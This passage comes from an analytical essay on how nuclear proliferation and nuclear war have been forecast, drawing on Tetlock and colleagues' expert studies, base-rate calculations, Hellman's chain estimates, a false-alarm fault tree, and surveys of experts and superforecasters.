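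The treaties don't explain why the alarms of the 1950s proved false, since US analysts had corrected most of them by 1960, three years before the test ban and eight before the NPT. American promises to defend allies were probably a better reason for West Germany or Italy not to build a bomb, but NATO had existed since 1949, so a forecaster in 1957 should have taken it into account. Sweden and Switzerland were outside NATO and didn't build a bomb either.

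The later warnings that proved wrong are easier to defend. The CIA's 1975 list included South Korea and Taiwan, both of which worked towards a bomb and stopped under American pressure. In a simple count these are two mistakes, but the CIA was right about what the countries wanted, and its warning may have helped to stop them. The NPT also held up better than many people feared. According to an essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Iran would be only the second country to abandon the treaty if it left.

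Forecasts of Soviet weapons show that a prediction can fail because analysts were mistaken or because policy later changed. In 1957 US analysts expected the Soviet Union to have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961. It had four, and no treaty explains the shortfall. In the late 1960s analysts expected as many as 7,000 Soviet launchers for shooting down missiles. The two governments then agreed to limit such defences, and the Soviet Union kept only about 100 launchers, around Moscow. We can't tell whether the second forecast would have been right without that agreement.

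It is also easy to give policy too much credit. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts and policymakers shared one view of nuclear history, which he calls the "proliferation paradigm", and that it limited the policies they considered. Anyone who assumes that most countries want a bomb will credit policy whenever a country doesn't build one.

### The forecasts of 1988 and 1997

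Unlike most of the forecasters in Yusuf's history, Tetlock's gave probabilities, and they answered the same questions for three lead times. Four of the 13 people who took part in 1988 were proliferation experts, meaning they had spent a good part of their careers on nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation. In 1997, 11 of the 34 were experts, and the instructions asked people to claim expertise only if they had written about the subject. The others were well-educated generalists.

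Each time, the forecasters estimated the chance that each of 20 countries would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. They did the same for a separate entry covering any terrorist group or other non-state actor. Most finished in about an hour.

India and Pakistan met this standard in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The India question appeared only in 1988 and the other two appeared both times, so 5 of the 42 questions at 25 years resolved "yes". South Africa secretly had bombs in 1988 but counted as a "no" because it had dismantled them before it announced them in 1993.

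Tetlock and colleagues report these Brier scores for proliferation and for a separate set of questions about borders:

| Questions | Share resolving "yes" | "No change" | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
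| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all three lead times, the proliferation experts averaged 0.034 and the non-experts 0.057. The experts' AUC was still 0.97 at 25 years, while the non-experts' had fallen from 0.93 to 0.89. Both groups were good at telling likely proliferators from unlikely ones, and the experts' advantage grew at longer lead times.

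The experts also raised fewer false alarms. When they gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-experts. Both groups still overestimated proliferation over 25 years, the experts by an average of 4 percentage points and the non-experts by 6. This is the same kind of error as in the old lists, but much smaller.

Tetlock and colleagues' reply to their critics gives the average 25-year forecasts for each country. The Brier scores below are calculated from those averages and the spread of answers around them.

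| Country | Declared and tested? | Experts' forecast | Non-experts' forecast | Experts' Brier score | Non-experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | yes | 75% | 54% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| North Korea | yes | 72% | 52% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Pakistan | yes | 71% | 51% | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Iran | no | 52% | 46% | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Iraq | no | 37% | 49% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Saudi Arabia | no | 6% | 14% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
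| Taiwan | no | 1% | 7% | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The non-experts knew which five countries to worry about but gave all of them roughly even odds. The experts distinguished India, North Korea and Pakistan from Iraq. The experts' forecasts were least accurate for Iran, where the non-experts did better.

In 1997, one forecaster explained that many states could build a bomb but that strong forces held them back. The forecaster expected India and Pakistan to declare their weapons soon, which they did the following year, and thought North Korea was 5 to 10 years away, which was also right. The forecaster found Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria harder to predict because Israel and the United States were watching them. Tetlock and colleagues say that most of the experts seem to have reasoned similarly.

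### Borders were harder

In 1997 the forecasters also answered 40 questions about secession and border changes, such as whether Quebec would leave Canada or Russia's border with Ukraine would move. Nine of the 34 forecasters counted as experts because they had written about secession, civil war or border disputes. Nine of the 40 changes happened within 25 years.

The border experts had no advantage over non-experts. They gave an average probability of 37% to border changes that happened within 25 years and 14% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 41% and 14%. Both groups beat the base rate. They expected too few border changes, whereas they had expected too much nuclear proliferation.

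Proliferation experts exaggerated proliferation less than non-experts did, and border experts underestimated conflict slightly more than non-experts did. Tetlock and colleagues had predicted that professional incentives would make both groups of experts exaggerate the dangers they study. The result counts against the idea that experts always do so.

### How strong is the evidence?

Sceptics of long-range forecasting have good reasons to doubt the proliferation result. Only three countries changed status, and two of those changes were linked, because Pakistan tested about two weeks after India and in response to it. Only four experts made forecasts for India.

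Some of the published figures sound more impressive than they are. Tetlock and colleagues say that a government that acted whenever an expert gave at least a 30% chance of proliferation within five years would have caught 82% of proliferation events, with a false-alarm rate of 4%. But only one such event happened within five years, Pakistan's test after the 1997 survey. The 82% means that nine of the eleven experts gave Pakistan at least a 30% chance.

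The questions were also mostly easy. Anyone who read the news could rule out Sweden or Brazil in 1997. The answer scale went up in steps of ten percentage points, and forecasters had to round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues counted a forecast as right if it was on the correct side of 50%. By that measure, the experts were right 96% of the time and the non-experts 94%. Always predicting no change would have been right about 92% of the time.

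Tetlock and colleagues reply that the experts still beat the non-experts when only the hard cases counted. One of their definitions of a hard case includes only the three countries that went nuclear. That test is unfair because it rewards whoever gives the highest probabilities, and somebody who said 90% for every country in the world would beat the experts. Adding Iran and Iraq makes the test more useful. Over the five countries, the experts' average Brier score is about 0.19 and the non-experts' is 0.28. Saying 50% each time would have scored 0.25, so only the experts showed any skill on the hard cases.

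A simple rule would have done nearly as well as the experts. The rule gives 50% to each country with an active weapons programme (Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Pakistan), 50% each to India and Israel because they had the bomb but hadn't declared it, and zero to everyone else. Its 25-year score would have been 0.07, compared with 0.05 for the experts and 0.08 for the non-experts. The rule is easier to think of now than it was in 1988, but it suggests that much of the experts' skill was knowing which programmes were serious.

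The statistical test makes the difference look more certain than it is. Tetlock and colleagues compared the two groups on 126 combinations of place, survey and lead time, and got a *t*-statistic of 4.5. The usual threshold for statistical significance is about 2. But the 126 results aren't independent, because they cover only 23 places, and Pakistan alone accounts for six of them. If we treat each place as a single observation with the same average advantage for experts, the *t*-statistic falls to about 1.9.

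Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They call the samples small and the schedule rushed, and say they are surprised to have found anything worth writing up. Their stated aim was only to find some subject on which people could forecast world politics 25 years ahead. The evidence is good enough to show that such a subject exists, but not to estimate how large the experts' advantage would be in another period.

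### If Iran had built a bomb

The result also depends on how close calls turned out. Tetlock and colleagues looked for countries whose nuclear status could plausibly have been different, and found only Iran. When they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had become a nuclear state between 2008 and 2022, the experts' advantage rose slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, because the experts had given that outcome a higher probability than the non-experts had.

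Their second scenario adds bombs in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya. Everyone's scores get much worse, and the experts' advantage shrinks to 0.36. In their later reply, Tetlock and colleagues warn that this advantage would vanish quickly if an Iranian bomb set off a chain reaction across the Arab world and beyond. The experts had been right to ignore that possibility, so their scores would worsen the most if it happened. The same would be true if there were a nuclear war, because the proliferation experts also gave that a lower probability over 25 years.

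In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main uranium enrichment sites. The attacks don't affect the experts' scores, because the last questions closed in 2022, but they show why the experts were so unsure. An expert in 1997 had to predict both whether Iran would try to build a bomb and whether somebody would stop it by force.

The border results also held under similar changes. When Tetlock and colleagues assumed that Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had become independent, the experts still did no better than the non-experts.

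### Why did the generalists do worse?

In *Nuclear cascades or more of the same* (2024), a commentary on the study, the political scientist Etel Solingen suggested an answer. According to Tetlock and colleagues, she thinks the generalists reasoned like neorealists, who hold that states must protect themselves because there is no world government to do it for them. On this view, a rich country with dangerous neighbours will eventually stop trusting its allies and build its own bomb. The experts also considered domestic politics, sanctions and the threat of attack.

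Tetlock and colleagues checked Solingen's idea against eight countries that a neorealist would worry about. The generalists gave higher probabilities than the experts for six of them, including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but not for Germany or Iran. This fits the idea, but the evidence is weak because the gaps were mostly small. The gap was five percentage points for Japan and South Korea, and four for the 12 other places that never went nuclear, which neorealists had less reason to worry about. The generalists may simply have known less and so spread their probabilities more evenly.

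Poast objected that a government told there is a 30% chance of an Iranian bomb would learn more from conditional forecasts, such as the risk if the United States lifted the sanctions that Iran most resents or threatened a massive attack. Tetlock and colleagues agree that their forecasts don't provide this. Kennedy's warning was conditional on the talks failing, but he didn't say how many nuclear powers he expected if they succeeded.

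### Fifty and a hundred years ahead

Tetlock and colleagues also extended the trend in accuracy beyond 25 years. They fitted a curve in which the Brier score after *t* years is

$$\frac{1}{1+(t/\alpha)^{-\beta}}$$

The score starts at zero, on the assumption that forecasters know the present, and rises towards 1 at a rate set by α and β. A curve of this kind through the proliferation experts' rounded scores at 5 and 25 years gives about 0.07 at 50 years and 0.11 at 100. Both scores are far better than those from always saying 50%. Non-experts' proliferation forecasts also beat that rule for a century, but both groups' forecasts about borders become no better than the rule soon after 50 years.

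The curves are a poor guide to the next century because each has two adjustable numbers and was fitted to only three lead times. A bigger problem is that the experts succeeded by judging programmes that already existed. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan and North Korea were working on theirs. A country that acquires nuclear weapons in 2090 may not have had a programme, a motive or even the same borders in 1997, so experts had nothing comparable to judge.

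### Sceptics and meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues call the two sides of this debate radical sceptics and moderate meliorists. The sceptics think that forecasting world politics more than a few years ahead is futile because small accidents can change the course of history. The meliorists think that some subjects are predictable and that people can learn to forecast them better. Each side can explain away almost any result. Sceptics can attribute the experts' success on proliferation to luck and easy questions, while meliorists can blame the experts' failure on borders on hurried work or an immature science.

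Tetlock and colleagues therefore want sceptics and meliorists to design the next study together and to say beforehand how much each possible result would change their minds. Each side would also choose some of the questions, to balance out any bias in the selection. They suggest that sceptics might predict that experts will have no advantage beyond five years, give or take 0.1 standard deviations, while meliorists might predict an advantage of 0.2, give or take 0.15.

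If both predictions follow a bell curve, another result of 0.4 would favour the meliorists by about 800 to 1. A result of zero would favour the sceptics by less than 4 to 1, because the meliorists' prediction is vaguer and allows for failure. The old result can't settle this bet, because everyone already knew it when Tetlock and colleagues came up with the numbers.

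## Where do probabilities of nuclear war come from?

Proliferation experts could judge weapons programmes that already existed, but there has never been a war in which two nuclear-armed states used their weapons on each other. Forecasters therefore have to count the years without nuclear war, multiply the chances of the steps that could lead to it, or ask people for their judgement. Their estimates range from about 0.02% to more than 1% a year, partly because the estimates cover different events.

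### Counting the quiet years

Between August 1945 and August 2026, 81 years passed without anyone using a nuclear weapon in war. Dividing zero uses by 81 years gives a risk of 0%, which is plainly too low. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician, avoids this by adding one imaginary year with the event and one without it. If something happened in *s* of the past *n* years, the chance that it will happen next year is

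$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

For nuclear weapons that is 1/83, or 1.2%.

Laplace's rule assumes a starting belief, or prior, that every yearly risk from 0 to 100% is equally likely. This is a strange assumption about nuclear war, since it implies a 50% chance of one in the first year. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on risks close to 0% or 100%. It in effect adds half a year with nuclear use and half a year without to the record, so the estimate becomes 0.5/82, or 0.6%. Over the next century, Laplace's rule gives a 55% chance of at least one use and the Jeffreys prior gives 33%.

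Both calculations use the same record, so the whole difference comes from the prior. When nothing has happened, the estimate is roughly the number of imaginary events the prior adds, divided by the number of years observed. Someone who added a tenth of an event would get about 0.1% a year, and we can't show from 81 years without an event that this is a worse choice than adding half an event or a whole one.

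Forecasters must also decide which years and events to count. Including 1945 as a year with nuclear use doubles the estimate from Laplace's rule to 2.4%. Starting the count in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, gives 1.3%. Participants in the XPT, the 2022 tournament, disagreed on what to count, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Most put the base rate at zero, because the tournament asked about the deaths of a tenth of humanity and the bombs of 1945 killed far fewer. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two events in 77 years, and some excluded them because they happened during a world war. One team noted that such choices could change the estimate tenfold or more.

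There is a good case for leaving 1945 out of the base rate, since only one country had the bomb then and nobody could retaliate. But a base rate for any nuclear use doesn't show how often a first use would grow into a large war. It also treats every year alike, although a year with a crisis is surely more dangerous than one without.

### Multiplying along a chain

Engineers estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened by splitting them into steps, some of which have happened before. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman illustrates this with Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal accident until July 2000. Then a tyre burst on one, the debris ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. Concorde's tyres had been failing at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and over a tenth of the failures had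 punctured a tank. An analyst could have seen that the first two steps were common and estimated the likelihood of the last two from fires on other aircraft.

In 2008 Hellman applied this method to nuclear war. He considered only crises involving Cuba and counted three events that could have started such a crisis: the American missiles deployed in Turkey from 1961, a threatened blockade of Cuba in the 1980s, and plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) gives his first three numbers.

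| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An event that could start a crisis | 6% a year | Three in 50 years |
| It leads to a major crisis | 33% | One of the three did |
| Somebody uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | His study of the Cuban missile crisis |
| This leads to full-scale war | 10–50% | Implied by his final range |

The first three steps give a 0.2–1% chance each year that somebody uses a nuclear weapon. For full-scale war, Hellman reported 0.02–0.5% a year. He called this a lower bound because it covers only one route to war, but that holds only if he didn't overestimate any of the steps.

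In the later work, Hellman puts the risk from all causes at roughly 1% a year. He compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. Every toss since 1955 has come up tails, but the coin nearly came up heads in 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. President Kennedy later put the odds of war in that crisis at between one in three and even. Hellman thinks the worst month of the crisis probably accounted for over 10% of the total risk since 1955.

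It is hard to assign a probability to a near miss. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Soviet submarine captain reportedly ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo before another officer talked him out of it. Hellman suggests that a chance of around 25% that they would have fired it "would not be unreasonable", since one of the two officers wanted to. But two officers are a tiny sample, and someone who thought the second officer was always likely to prevail could defend 5%.

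The war in Ukraine made Hellman much more pessimistic. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) said the world had been playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years and was now playing it every year that the war continued. With a six-chamber revolver, that raises the annual probability of nuclear war from about 1% to about 17%.

A chain can also help people who don't trust their own guesses. Scoblic and Mandel (2022) wrote that nobody could know the true probability that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and used 95% as a nearly worst-case value for tactical weapons. If the chance of a NATO-Russia war were 2%, even a 95% chance of nuclear use in that war would make the combined risk only 1.9%. This gives a useful upper limit on the risk from that one route, if the forecaster can estimate the chance of war.

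### A war started by a false alarm

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models one type of nuclear war in much more detail, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch what they believe is a counterattack. The model is a fault tree, which starts with the disaster and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

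An American warning can pass through three levels. Officers hold a first conference when one type of sensor, such as a satellite, detects a possible launch. They hold a second if another type, such as radar, confirms it. If they are then highly confident, they brief the president, who decides whether to launch before the missiles arrive. Between 1977 and 1983, the only years with published figures, there were 43 to 255 first-level alarms a year. Second-level alarms occurred in three of those years, with two in each. No American alarm is known to have reached the president, but Russian leaders considered retaliating in 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket looked like an incoming missile.

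Barrett and colleagues assume that the Russian system works in much the same way and that alarm rates haven't changed. The averages of their inputs give a rough version of the calculation for normal times:

1. The two countries together have about 1.7 second-level alarms a year.
2. Each has about a 1.5% chance of reaching a leader. This is Laplace's rule applied to about 63 alarms since 1975, which the model treats as if none had reached a leader. Counting the Norwegian rocket as one that did would roughly double the chance.
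3. The leader has a 33% chance of launching. This is Laplace's rule again, applied to one case, the Norwegian rocket, in which the leader didn't launch.

Multiplying these gives about 0.9% a year. Two of the three steps use the same rule as counting quiet years, and so depend on the same prior, even though the method looks very different. Halving the number of alarms in the first step would also hardly change the final answer, because the record would then provide less evidence that alarms seldom reach a leader, and the rule would nearly double the estimate of that chance. Barrett and colleagues noticed that cutting the false alarm rate in their model reduced the risk by less than they expected from the cut alone.

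Crises roughly double the risk, although the two countries would spend only about half a day a year in one on average. In a crisis, an alarm from a single type of sensor could be enough to lead to a launch if nobody explained it in time. Officers typically need about three and a half minutes to explain an alarm. If Russian leaders had 16 minutes to respond to missiles from the United States, only about 1% of alarms would remain unexplained that long. If the missiles seemed to come from a submarine near the coast, the leaders would have almost no time, so nearly every alarm would still be unexplained when they had to decide. Barrett and colleagues had no past case to help them estimate how likely a leader would be to launch in a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

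They ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median risk was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. When they assumed that leaders would never believe a false alarm outside a crisis, the median fell to 0.3%.

Barrett and colleagues' median is about the same as Hellman's 1%, but his figure covers every cause of nuclear war. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) lists seven kinds of route to nuclear war, including deliberate first strikes, escalation and unauthorised launches. If both estimates were exactly right, the routes that Barrett and colleagues left out would add almost no risk. The intervals are wide enough that the two estimates don't contradict each other, but their agreement isn't much evidence for either, especially as Barrett and colleagues took their estimate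 of how often crises occur from Hellman.

### Is a false alarm a near miss?

The model's estimate depends heavily on how close the false alarms came to causing a war. If a leader in normal times had a 1% chance of launching on a mistaken warning instead of 33%, the risk outside crises would fall from 0.9% a year to about 0.03%. The Norwegian rocket incident is only one case, which is too little evidence to choose between 1% and 33%.

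Every alarm so far has ended with people recognising the mistake or choosing to wait. A sceptic can reasonably take this as evidence that the checks work, and someone more worried can reasonably reply that they only have to fail once. They disagree about how likely the last check was to fail, which can't be determined from the outcomes alone. Some XPT participants tried to settle the disagreement by listing near misses and estimating the chance that each would have led to war. Others pointed out that this adds a new guess for every incident.

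The list of known close calls is also incomplete. Bennett explains that secrecy biases which ones researchers know about, and that case studies can't give precise estimates of past risks. Finding more close calls wouldn't necessarily raise the estimated risk, because it would also mean that more of them had ended without war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 scenarios but doesn't assign them probabilities.

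The model is more useful for comparing precautions than for estimating the total risk, because the unknown chance that a leader would launch affects the risk both with and without each precaution. Barrett and colleagues estimated that if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. Keeping both countries' forces at a lower state of alert half the time would cut it to 0.5%. RAND found that the United States doesn't appear to use any method consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

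### Asking experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network, a group that works to reduce nuclear risk, ran the largest survey of nuclear experts in 2024. Williams, Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045 (*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 2024).

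| Group | Respondents | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 110 | 5% | 1–18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15–2.3% |
| US public | 401 | 10% | 1–35% |

To qualify as experts, participants needed five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. Williams and colleagues emailed 514 people directly and asked prospective participants to nominate two people who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree. This should have brought in a range of opinions, although people who think nuclear war is likely may be more inclined to make a career of preventing it. Few of the experts came from East Asia, eastern Europe or the Middle East.

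The experts disagreed with one another more than their median differed from the superforecasters' median. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of 1% or less, and another quarter gave 18.5% or more. Those with high forecasts pointed to tension between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the weakening of arms control. Those with low forecasts replied that nobody had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, that leaders know an attack would bring retaliation, and that killing 10 million people would probably require an extensive attack on major cities.

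General views on nuclear policy do not easily explain the fivefold gap between the medians. Williams and colleagues asked both groups how robust deterrence is, whether a nuclear strike would lead to retaliation, whether complete disarmament is desirable and whether nuclear energy helps weapons spread, and found no statistically significant differences between their answers.

Respondents also estimated how likely certain events were to happen before 2030 and how each would change the forecast for 2045. A multiplier of 2 means the event would double the risk.

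| Event before 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: multiplier | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear attack | 1% | 4 | 0.5% | 6.7 |
| Nuclear attack launched by mistake | 1.3% | 3 | 0.1% | 3 |
| Accidental nuclear explosion | 1% | 1 | 0.05% | 1 |
| Fighting between Russia and the US kills over 500 people in a year | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
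| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |

These answers can be compared with the fault tree because Williams and colleagues used the same definition of a mistaken attack. The experts' 1.3% works out to about 0.2% a year, and the superforecasters' 0.1% to about 0.02%. The fault tree's median of 0.9% is several times the experts' annual figure and about fifty times the superforecasters', even though it covers only two countries.

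The experts' forecasts of nuclear catastrophe depend heavily on whether China invades Taiwan. An expert who held the median view on every question would put the chance at 11.5% if China invaded by 2030 and 2.8% if it didn't. More than half of the total risk would come from futures with an invasion, although in some of them the catastrophe might start elsewhere.

About 15% of participants would *lower* their forecast after an accidental explosion, because the shock might prompt governments to take more care. Other answers were inconsistent. For example, some put the risk below the forecaster's overall estimate both if an event happened and if it didn't. A third of participants had at least one forecast removed for such inconsistency or for contradicting their written reasons, though this affected fewer than 5% of all forecasts.

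### Could policies reduce the risk?

Williams and colleagues then asked participants how much each of six policies would reduce the risk. Participants had to count only the effect of the policy itself. For example, they had to ignore that a treaty might also be a sign of improving relations between two countries.

| Policy | Experts: cut in risk | Superforecasters: cut in risk | Experts: chance of adoption |
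|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications between all nuclear states | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| Reviews by all nuclear states of how accidents or mistakes could lead to nuclear use | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Limits on high-risk AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| All nuclear states ratify the test ban treaty | 10% | 5% | 6.5% |
| US president loses sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% |
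| Treaty to stop making material for bombs | 9% | 3% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | not asked |

Participants who favoured the communications network often mentioned the Cuban missile crisis. Doubters noted that some governments have ignored existing hotlines. Ending the president's sole authority was the most controversial policy. About one participant in ten thought it would increase the risk, because it could slow an American response or weaken deterrence.

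These are opinions about untested policies, so they can't show that the network would prevent a war. But experts and superforecasters, who gave very different estimates of the total risk, both ranked the network first and the reviews second as policies to fund.

### The XPT estimates

In the XPT, participants forecast a much larger catastrophe, in which nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity within five years.

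| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Human extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.8% | 4% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% | 0.55% |

The experts' median was twice the superforecasters' for the catastrophe but more than seven times as high for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests, than about the chance of war. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, and others doubted that a global war would. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) also considers both the likelihood and the consequences highly uncertain, but he rejects the claim that nuclear war threatens human existence.

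The superforecasters' answers in the two studies don't fit together well. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so the XPT catastrophe is roughly 80 times as deadly as the one in the 2024 survey and must be less likely over the same period. Yet the superforecasters' XPT median for 2050 implies a risk of about 0.06% a year, slightly more than the 0.05% implied by their 2045 answer in the later survey. The groups had different members, and their views may have changed in two years. Even so, estimates this small don't seem precise enough to distinguish the risk of 10 million deaths from the risk of 800 million.

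Both studies also predate February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired. Its end might raise the forecasts, but probably by less than one might think, because the 2024 participants knew the expiry date and many had already counted the weakening of arms control as a danger.

### Do the numbers inform or mislead?

Here are the main estimates as yearly risks.

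| Source | Event | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | Any use in war | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys prior | Any use in war | 0.6% |
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war after a crisis involving Cuba | 0.02–0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch after a false alarm | 0.9% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Over 10 million deaths | 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | Over 10 million deaths | 0.05% |
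| XPT experts, to 2100 | Over 10% of humanity killed | 0.11% |
| XPT superforecasters, to 2100 | Over 10% of humanity killed | 0.05% |

Some of these estimates are compatible. If the risk of any nuclear use were 1.2% a year and one use in five led to 10 million deaths, the annual risk of a disaster that large would be 0.24%, almost exactly the experts' figure. The experts' forecasts imply a similar share, since a deliberate attack would raise their forecast from 5% to 20%. Reaching the superforecasters' figure would require assuming either a much lower risk of any use or a much higher chance that a war would stay small.

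The US Congress ordered the National Academies study to find out how well such methods work. The study's committee made no estimate of its own. It concluded that there is little direct evidence about the probability of nuclear war and that analysts often have only expert opinion to rely on. It also said that relative risks may be more useful to decision-makers than absolute ones, and easier to explain.

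Some specialists doubt that anyone should estimate the absolute risk of nuclear war. A nuclear-policy scholar writing on Metaculus did not object to forecasting in general and had asked experts to forecast North Korean nuclear tests. But forecasting the use of a nuclear weapon seemed different to the scholar, because there has been only one nuclear war and it offers few lessons. Giving an estimate to a decimal place can also make a guess look like a measurement. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this danger and recommend that experts say how confident they are and how they reached their numbers.

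They reply that words can mislead too. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a 30% chance of success, but they told Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good. Leaders also can't avoid judging such risks. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) points to the Cuban missile crisis, in which hawks favoured whatever seemed most likely to remove the missiles and doves favoured whatever seemed least likely to start a nuclear war. Both groups relied on forecasts, whether or not they attached numbers to them.

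Whether the numbers are good enough depends on the decision. The median expert thought the crisis network would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.85 percentage points, and that giving a nonprofit $500 million to promote it would raise its chance of adoption from 15% to 25%. Multiplying these medians, the grant would cut the risk by about 0.09 percentage points and save at least 8,500 lives on average. The superforecasters' figures give about 800 lives. A funder choosing between nuclear policies could ignore this tenfold gap, because both groups ranked the network first, but one choosing between nuclear policy and malaria nets would have to take it into account.

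## What do eighty years without nuclear war show about the estimates?

One way to test the estimates of nuclear risk is to ask how well each fits the 81 years without nuclear use in war. If the risk is *p* in every year, the chance of such a record is

$$(1-p)^{81}$$

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear use |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.02% | 98% |

The ratio between two of these chances, called a likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the record supports one estimate over another. The record supports 1% over 5% by 28 to 1, but 0.1% over 1% by only 2 to 1. Someone who initially thought 1% was ten times as likely to be right as 0.1% should still think it about five times as likely.

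The record is good evidence against very high estimates. A yearly risk of 3.6% would have had only a 5% chance of producing 81 years without nuclear war. But none of the main estimates is that high, and the record does little to distinguish between them. It would take about 330 years without nuclear war to favour a yearly risk of 0.1% over one of 1% by 20 to 1. The record also can't confirm the 1.2% from Laplace's rule or the 0.6% from the Jeffreys prior, because both were calculated from it.

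We won't learn much about which estimate is right from more years without a nuclear catastrophe. In the 2024 expert study, the median chance of a catastrophe by 2045 was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. If none happens, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a 99% chance and the experts 95%, a ratio of 1.04. Someone who now thinks the two estimates are equally likely to be right should then give the lower one a 51% chance. A catastrophe would favour the experts' estimate by 5 to 1. It would take about 73 such periods in a row without a catastrophe, or more than 1,500 years, to favour the superforecasters' estimate by even 20 to 1.

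### The Lugar survey

Some forecasts of nuclear attack covered periods that have now ended. In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 security experts, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey On Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005) reports their estimates of the chance of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion" anywhere in the world. The median was 10% within five years and 20% within ten. The averages were higher, at 16.4% and 29.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. Four respondents were certain that an attack would happen within ten years, and one was certain that it wouldn't.

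In December 2009, shortly before the first deadline, one of the 85 forecasters listed the group's forecasts in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009). No attack occurred, so the four who were certain of one were wrong, but this is only weak evidence against the other forecasts. The median ten-year forecast has a Brier score of 0.04, and ten years without an attack favour a forecast of 5% over one of 20% by only 1.2 to 1.

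The choice between such numbers can still matter a great deal. Johns Hopkins APL (2024), a defence research laboratory, reproduces a passage about the survey which notes that 62% of respondents gave a ten-year risk between 10% and 50%, and that the top of this range would justify five times as much defensive spending as the bottom. Ten years of peace favour the bottom over the top by just 1.8 to 1. (The passage also describes the forecasts as being about an attack on the United States, which would make them far more alarming than they were.)

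The survey's other questions are more revealing. The median respondent expected four more countries to have nuclear weapons within ten years and six within twenty. Only North Korea has tested one since, so 69 of the 77 ten-year answers and 60 of the 63 twenty-year answers were too high. The median estimate of the chance that a dirty bomb would contaminate a major part of a city within ten years was 40%, and none did. Lugar thought the answers implied a risk of up to 70% that terrorists or governments would carry out a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical attack within the decade. The chemical forecast is hard to score because insurgents in Iraq set off several chlorine truck bombs in 2006 and 2007, though the explosions seem to have caused most of the deaths.

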